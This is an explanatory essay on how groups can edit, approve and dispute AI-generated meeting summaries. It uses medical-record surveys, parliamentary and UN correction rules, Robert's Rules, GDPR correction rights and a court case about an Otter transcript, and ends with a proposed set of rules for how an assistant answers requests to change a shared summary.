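*Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record*, a national survey in Sweden, found that 51 percent of mental health patients had seen an error in their records and 35 percent had seen an omission. Some patients probably overlooked omissions, though there may simply have been fewer of them. In a meeting summary, Farah might similarly not notice that a point Hana made about the client's plans was missing.

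Reviewers also can't see patterns that appear only across many records. In tests of AI summaries of care notes, words such as "disabled" and "complex" appeared significantly more often in descriptions of men than of women, according to the LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care*. The summaries were more likely to omit women's needs or describe them more mildly. A woman who reads that she "manages well" might accept it without knowing that the software would have described a man with the same needs as unable to manage. To find a similar bias against junior staff in meeting summaries, a company would have to compare many summaries with their transcripts.

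### Why people do not object

Many people who find a mistake do nothing about it. In the Swedish survey, about 42 percent of respondents took no action after finding an error or omission, and the figure was almost the same for mental health patients as for others. PSNet's *Speaking up about patient-perceived serious visit note errors* (2021) summarizes an American survey in which only about half of the patients and families who saw a serious mistake reported it. Patients may do nothing because a mistake seems minor, but that is a less likely reason when they consider it serious.

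Adolescents and young adults found errors about as often as older adults but were less likely to speak up, according to OpenNotes, a research group that promotes sharing medical notes with patients. They gave fear of conflict and not knowing enough as reasons.

Another reason is that objecting may not work. Some patients told Bell and colleagues that doctors had fixed mistakes at once, but others had received no reply or had tried repeatedly without success. One wrote that the record was "STILL wrong". Someone who has had that experience may not bother to report the next mistake.

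Reading also takes time. Some of the interviewees in the Canadian study admitted they had not read their transcripts carefully because they were too long. A summary is much shorter, but people in several meetings a day may still leave most of their summaries unopened. If Goran doesn't reply, he may agree with the text, dislike it but want to avoid an argument, or not have read it, so a rule that treats silence as approval may count him as agreeing when he doesn't.

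People with less education, or who speak another language at home, seem less likely to object. After adjusting for health, age, the number of notes read and other factors, Bell and colleagues found that patients with no more than a high school education were 43 percent less likely than college graduates to report finding a serious mistake. Those who mainly spoke a language other than English or Spanish at home were 40 percent less likely than English speakers to report one. Doctors probably don't write more accurate notes about these patients, so it's more likely that the patients notice fewer mistakes or feel less sure that they have found one.

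Deference has a similar effect. *Patient identification of diagnostic safety blindspots* found that patients who left decisions to their doctors were less likely to report problems in their notes, as were Black and Asian patients.

Nobody has published similar figures for meeting summaries, but the same differences probably exist at work. If Goran spoke English as a second language and usually deferred to Dana, he would be less likely than Eli to challenge a sentence about himself. Speech recognition can also be less accurate with accented English, so the software might make more mistakes about Goran. Dana could then receive several corrections from Eli and none from Goran, and wrongly conclude that the summary had reported Goran accurately.

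## Rules for editing, approving and disputing a summary

Whether Dana may treat Goran's silence as agreement depends on how the group edits and approves its summaries. Committees and legislatures have long had rules for correcting minutes and transcripts. Applying those rules to AI summaries is an inference based on the similarity of the disputes.

| Rule | Who can block a change | Who sees the change | How the rule fails |
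|---|---|---|---|
| One editor | The editor | Often only the editor | The editor can ignore a correct objection |
| Open editing with a visible history | Nobody, but anyone can undo it | Anyone who opens the history | People keep undoing each other's edits |
| Comments without editing | Whoever controls the text | Anyone who can open the document | Comments get lost when someone copies the text |
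| Speakers control their own lines | The speaker | Everyone, if the text marks changes | Speakers can improve what they said, and nobody owns "the team agreed" |
| A deadline, after which silence counts as consent | Anyone who objects in time | Everyone who gets the draft | It binds people who never read the draft |
| Approval by the group | A majority | Everyone at the approval meeting | It is slow, and a majority can approve a false sentence |
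| An attached note of disagreement | Nobody can block the note | Anyone who gets the note with the summary | The disputed sentence stays in the text |

Groups can combine these rules. For example, Dana could be the only editor but accept comments, or the group could set a deadline for objections and vote only on those that arrive in time.

A visible edit history makes open editing safer, because Goran can see who removed Farah's test date and when. But most people will read only the current text, which doesn't show that anyone disputed it. Comments are easier to notice than the history and less risky than open editing, so Dana's company could let Hana comment even if it didn't want a client to edit its records, though whoever controls the text could still leave her comment unanswered.

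### Letting speakers correct their own words

The US House of Representatives lets its members correct only technical, grammatical and typographical errors in the record of their speeches. The Congressional Record must be a substantially verbatim account of what members said, according to GPO's *House Practice*, a guide to the House's procedures. Only the member who spoke can authorize a correction. Members need the permission of the whole House to delete an unparliamentary remark, such as an insult to a colleague.

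Under Congress's more precise printing rules, a revision may not delete or replace correct material, or add new subject matter. By that standard, Dana could fix "skipping on 1 March" if the software had misheard "shipping", but could not delete "let's aim for the 1st".

On most days, House members must return their transcripts by 5 p.m. or two hours after the House adjourns, whichever is later, according to Budget Counsel's *House Rules and Manual*. Older guidance for members, *Parliamentary Outreach Program*, asks them to return a transcript promptly so that others in the same debate can correct their parts. One speaker's edit can also change how another's reply reads. If Dana changed the proposed date to 1 April, Farah's remark that tests end on 20 March would look like support for the new date.

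The House often relaxes these limits by letting members "revise and extend" their remarks. The additions appear in a different type style, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A User's Guide to the Congressional Record*, so readers can tell them from spoken remarks. The Senate has marked unspoken material with black bullets, but according to Roll Call's *The Making of the Congressional Record* (2005), a senator could avoid the bullets by saying a line or two and then asking for the full statement to appear as if spoken. Marking additions therefore protects readers only if speakers cannot opt out of it.

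Hansard, the official report of the UK Parliament, is edited more heavily. Its editors remove repetition and fix obvious mistakes, but must keep anything that adds to the meaning of a speech or illustrates its argument. MPs can suggest corrections, but the editors, who took no part in the debate, decide whether to accept them. An MP who gave the House a wrong figure can publish a separate correction, which leaves the original speech as it was. Farah could fix a wrong test date in the same way.

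The summary records of United Nations committees are a closer comparison, because they condense speeches and report them in the third person. A notice on the first page typically gives delegations a week to send corrections, which they must set out in a memorandum and mark on a copy of the record. The UN then publishes the corrections in a separate document called a corrigendum. This keeps the original available, but someone who reads only the original may miss the correction.

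All three systems work best when each sentence reports what one person said. "The team agreed to aim for 1 March" attributes a position to the whole team, so it is unclear who may correct it. The fairest rule is probably that everyone the sentence describes must accept it. If one member, Farah, does not, the summary should name only the people who spoke for the date. Farah could then block "the team agreed", but could not block or change "Dana asked the team to aim for 1 March".

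When members of the House disagree about the Congressional Record, the House can settle the dispute. Some motions to correct the Record take priority over ordinary business, according to the GPO. A team has no such procedure unless it creates one, such as a vote on disputed sentences.

### Approval by the group

Robert's Rules of Order, an American manual of meeting procedure, gives the final decision on minutes to the group. Until then they are "simply the secretary's version of events", according to Civility's *How Do You Approve or Correct Minutes?*. The procedure, as National Parliamentarian's *Questions & Answers* describes it, has four steps:

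1. The secretary circulates the draft or reads it aloud.
2. The chair asks for corrections.
3. If nobody objects to a correction, it goes in. If somebody does, the group treats it as an amendment, which it can debate and vote on.
4. When nobody has any more corrections, the chair declares the minutes approved.

The group never votes on the minutes as a whole. The manual's latest edition dropped a statement that approval normally happens by unanimous consent, according to a list of changes from Robert's Rules of Order (2020). The only way to object is to offer a correction, so Farah could not hold up the March summary by calling it unfair and would have to propose other wording. This keeps disputes short and specific. However, members who missed the meeting may also take part, so someone who didn't hear Farah speak could help decide what Farah had said.

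Later readers can see what was corrected only if the group made the correction after approving the minutes. Before approval, the secretary changes the draft, and the next minutes record only that the group approved it "as corrected". After approval, a correction needs a formal motion, and the secretary leaves the original wording in place with a note in the margin. Changing a draft without marking the correction makes sense if few people have seen it. But an AI summary may reach dozens of people within a few minutes, so corrections to it should be visible even before approval.

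Robert's Rules avoids many arguments by leaving most of the discussion out of the minutes. Minutes record what a group did, and the manual treats summarizing what people said as improper. A member also may not use a correction to add what "someone wishes had been said", as Civility puts it. Nobody in the March meeting proposed a motion or voted, so strict minutes would be accurate but would probably omit both the target and the test date, making them useless to Hana's colleagues.

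York University's *Minute-Taking Tips and Techniques* also recommends that governing bodies record only actions, and it advises against naming people alongside their opinions. For informal groups, it suggests a summary of tasks and "items agreed to". That would suit the March meeting better, although Dana and Farah disagree about whether the team agreed to anything.

Approval can also lead to the loss of evidence. York advises committees to destroy the secretary's working notes once they have approved the minutes, and to keep a recording only until they have an approved summary. If Farah noticed a mistake a month later, she could still ask for a correction but might have nothing to support it. The Queensland Government's *Records of meetings, conversations and messages* does not require agencies to keep a recording as the official record when they have official minutes, though other retention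 rules may apply to the recording.

The March group may never meet again with Hana present, so approval at the next meeting is impractical. Dummies suggests that groups that meet rarely have a committee approve the minutes. Dana and Farah could do this for the March summary, since they are the most likely to disagree about it.

### Treating silence as consent

Procore's *The Art of Meeting Minutes*, a construction firm's guide, describes a faster procedure. The firm sends minutes within 24 hours of a meeting, and everyone involved has 48 hours from receipt to report discrepancies. Errors and omissions that nobody challenges "become the permanent record".

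The guide gives a good reason for hurrying. After two weeks, the project may have changed, and people may want the minutes to record something other than what they discussed. A late request to change the minutes is therefore more likely to be a revision than a correction.

The guide gives the example of a site manager who explains a one-week delay to the client's representative, who accepts it. Two months later the representative, under pressure to finish on time, conveniently forgets. The minutes protect the manager only if they make clear who agreed to what, so the guide requires full names instead of "we" or "they". "The team agreed" would break that rule even if Farah had not objected.

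When people disagree, the firm's minutes should give each side's position, what each will do about the problem, and when. The March meeting did not cover next steps. The writer could ask Dana and Farah about them afterward, but should date their answers so that nobody mistakes them for part of the meeting.

The deadline works less well as proof of consent because, as the Canadian interview study showed, many people never reply. A construction company with money at stake has good reason to read every set of minutes, but Goran may receive several summaries a day. A deadline can still determine when a draft becomes final, as long as the summary is then labelled with something like "no corrections received by Wednesday" rather than "agreed by all".

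### The March dispute under three rules

Suppose the March meeting ends at 10:00 on a Monday, and Dana sends everyone this draft half an hour later:

> The team agreed to aim for 1 March. Farah's tests end on 20 March.

At 14:00 on Wednesday, Farah objects that she never agreed to the date and asks for the first sentence to read "Dana asked the team to aim for 1 March". The total in the table is based on assumed times of two minutes to read the draft, five for Farah to find the evidence and write the objection, and three for Dana to check it. The total includes reading time for Farah alone when Dana is the only editor, and for all four recipients under the other rules. Under group approval, all five people also spend five minutes discussing the objection at their next weekly meeting.

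| Rule | Final text | Total working time | When the text is final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana is the only editor | Farah's wording if Dana accepts it, otherwise "The team agreed" | 10 minutes | Wednesday |
| 48 hours to object | "The team agreed", because Farah is three and a half hours late | 16 minutes | Wednesday, 10:30 |
| Approval by the group | Farah's wording if nobody objects or a majority supports it, otherwise "The team agreed" | 41 minutes | The following Monday |

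The 48-hour rule works worse here because Dana sent the summary quickly. If Dana had waited until 10:00 on Tuesday, as the construction firm's guide allows, Farah's objection would have arrived in time. Under the guide, the summary would then give both positions: "Dana asked the team to aim for 1 March. Farah said tests end on 20 March." Software that sends summaries within minutes therefore needs a longer window than human minute-takers need, or one that starts the next morning.

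Group approval takes the most effort, and it can still leave a false sentence in place. Under Robert's Rules, a majority means more than half of the votes cast, and abstentions do not count. Suppose Hana is a guest and has no vote. If Farah and Goran vote for the correction and Dana and Eli vote against it, the vote is tied and "the team agreed" stays. If Eli abstains, the correction passes by two votes to one, even though the recording is the same.

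Checking the transcript first would prevent much of this, since it shows that only Dana spoke in favor of 1 March. If Dana replied that silence counts as agreement on this team, the summary could quote what each person said. The group could then vote only on what to include, such as the start of the marketing campaign.

### Notes of disagreement and the right to correct personal data

If Dana refuses to change the draft, Farah could attach a note: "Farah, Wednesday: I did not agree to this date." The note takes a minute to write, and Dana does not have to concede anything. But readers then have to decide whom to believe, and the note is useful only if it stays with the summary.

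US medical privacy rules address that weakness. Under HIPAA, a patient whose doctor refuses to amend a record can file a statement of disagreement. The doctor may add a rebuttal, but must include the patient's statement, or an accurate summary of it, when later disclosing the disputed information. A shared summary could work the same way if the software copied Farah's note along with the sentence it disputes.

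A patient may still lack the evidence to win the dispute. According to the AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, a Washington judge ruled in 2026 that patients have no right to the audio behind AI-drafted notes, because the judge considered the audio similar to handwritten notes. Farah might also lack that evidence if only Dana could open the March transcript.

European law gives people a stronger right. Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles them to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected without undue delay. They can also have incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement of their own, but whether data is incomplete depends on the purpose of the record. Whoever decides why and how to use the data must make the change. For the March summary, that would normally be Dana's company.

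"Farah promised to finish by 1 March" is clearly personal data about Farah. "The team agreed" is less clear, though readers who know who is on the team could connect it to her. The company would normally have a month to respond, compared with the construction firm's two days. It would also have to tell the summary's recipients about the correction, unless that was impossible or took disproportionate effort. This duty may be the most useful part of the law for Farah, because Hana's colleagues might otherwise keep relying on the first version.

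In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant's exam script under an earlier EU law, the Court of Justice made a distinction similar to the one between correction and revision. A candidate cannot fix wrong answers using the right to correct personal data, because the script is meant to show what the candidate knew at the time. But the right would apply if examiners had mixed up the scripts and attributed someone else's answers to the candidate. By the same reasoning, Dana could not use it to change a target date from 1 March to 20 March, but Goran could use it to have his own words attributed to him.

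Opinions are harder to correct. According to guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which applies Britain's version of the GDPR, a recorded opinion is difficult to call inaccurate if the record makes clear that it is an opinion and, where appropriate, whose it is. Farah would therefore have a better case against "Farah was too cautious" than against "Dana thought Farah was too cautious". If an organization refuses a correction, the regulator recommends adding a note that the person disputes the data and why.

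The right protects Farah from false statements about her, but she would find it much harder to use against a summary that left out the tests and did not mention her. It also does not determine who should edit the summary.

### An AI transcript in court

How people check and approve a record can also matter if they later need it as evidence. In *Camarillo Hospitality v. G6 Hospitality*, Camarillo, a motel operator, sued G6, the company behind the Motel 6 brand, over money from online bookings. A court had ordered G6 to release some of the money, and Camarillo argued that G6 had not complied. The federal court for the Eastern District of California told the two sides to meet and narrow their disagreements, which they did on Microsoft Teams.

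Camarillo then filed "transcripts" of that meeting that the notetaker Otter had generated automatically, and argued that they contained admissions by G6. G6's lawyer replied that the recording was illegal because he had not consented to it. According to Lathrop GPM's *California Federal Court Orders Hospitality Franchisor to Show Cause Regarding Civil Contempt*, the court concluded that neither side knew how Otter worked or whether its record was accurate. The court therefore did not rely on the transcripts in its order of 24 April 2026.

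The blog post *Your AI Meeting Summary Is Probably Missing Something* quotes Judge Jennifer Thurston as writing that "no party has made any effort to demonstrate its accuracy or trustworthiness". It also reports that nobody in the meeting had started the recording or knew about it. Lewitt Hackman's *Franchise 101* gives the case number as 26-cv-01906.

The judge found that nobody had shown the transcripts were accurate, but did not find that they were inaccurate. Camarillo still won part of its motion without them. Nobody disputed that G6 had failed to release $406,958 on time, according to Buchalter's *Camarillo Hospitality LLC v. G6 Hospitality LLC* (2026), and the court ordered G6 to pay within 48 hours or explain why it should not be held in contempt.

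One order about a transcript suggests that anyone who may need an AI summary in a dispute should keep the recording, a history of the edits, and the name of someone who attended and can confirm the text. That single order does not establish how courts will treat AI summaries. The group's approval would help show that people had accepted the account, but their failure to object by a deadline would show much less, especially if some did not know that the notetaker was running.

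In December 2026, the Texas Supreme Court ruled that state law does not require certified court reporters to prepare transcripts of depositions, the testimony witnesses give before a trial (ABA Journal, *Texas Supreme Court clears way for AI deposition transcripts*, 2026). The ruling makes it easier for lawyers to use AI, but it does not settle whether a particular transcript is accurate.

### When someone asks the assistant to change a summary

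Suppose Dana tells the assistant, "Say that we confirmed 1 March." The assistant can make the change, first show it to the people it affects, or decline. If the text is still Dana's private draft, the assistant can warn that the transcript has "aim for" and let Dana decide. Once others rely on the summary, the assistant needs stricter rules. The table suggests rules for a summary that all five people have received.

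| Request | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dana: fix the spelling of Hana's name | Make the change | It affects nobody's position |
| Farah: change "the team agreed" to "Dana asked the team" | Make the change and tell everyone | The transcript supports it, but people have read the old version |
| Goran: take my name off the remark about tests | Show it to Farah and Dana first | Farah would lose a named supporter, and Dana may need to know whom to ask |
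| Farah: say that I objected to shipping untested | Add a dated comment | Farah may have meant this but did not say it |
| Dana: we are now aiming for 20 March | Add a dated update | It is new information, not a correction |
| Dana: delete the test date | Decline, and offer a shorter line that keeps it | The target alone would mislead readers |
| Eli: say that 1 March is confirmed | Decline, and quote Dana's words | The transcript contradicts it |

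People also correct themselves while speaking. PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* warns that AI transcripts preserve statements the speaker quickly corrected, which human minutes usually leave out. If Dana had said "the 1st of April, sorry, March", the assistant should readily remove "April" from the summary, because everyone heard Dana withdraw it.

Dana is responsible for the release and could confirm 1 March at any time. The summary could then include "Dana confirmed 1 March on Thursday". The assistant would decline only to report that Dana had confirmed the date on Monday, so it would not be overruling Dana's decision about the release.

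The transcript may credit Goran's words to Farah, so declining should not settle the dispute. If Goran complains, the assistant should point to any saved recording or offer to attach his objection. If no transcript or recording survives, the assistant cannot tell who is right and should show any disputed change to everyone the change names or describes.

Some changes cannot wait for other people to reply. If the summary reveals Farah's medical appointment, the assistant should hide that line at once, then tell the others it has removed private information, without repeating it. Dana could misuse this exception by calling the test date confidential. The assistant could hide the date from Hana if company policy required it, but Farah and Goran should still be able to see and challenge the removal.

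If the assistant asked people about every change, they would soon start ignoring the messages. It could list minor changes in one daily notice and treat silence as consent to them. It should ask directly before it weakens the wording of someone's objection or gives someone a new task, and keep the old wording until that person answers.

These rules also depend on the editing software. If Dana can open the document and type "confirmed" herself, the assistant's refusal to do so will achieve little. A visible history would at least show that Dana made the change, and the assistant could alert Farah to any manual edit that contradicts the transcript. The company would have to turn these alerts on for every shared summary, because a host would be most tempted to switch them off before an edit like changing "aiming for" to "confirmed".
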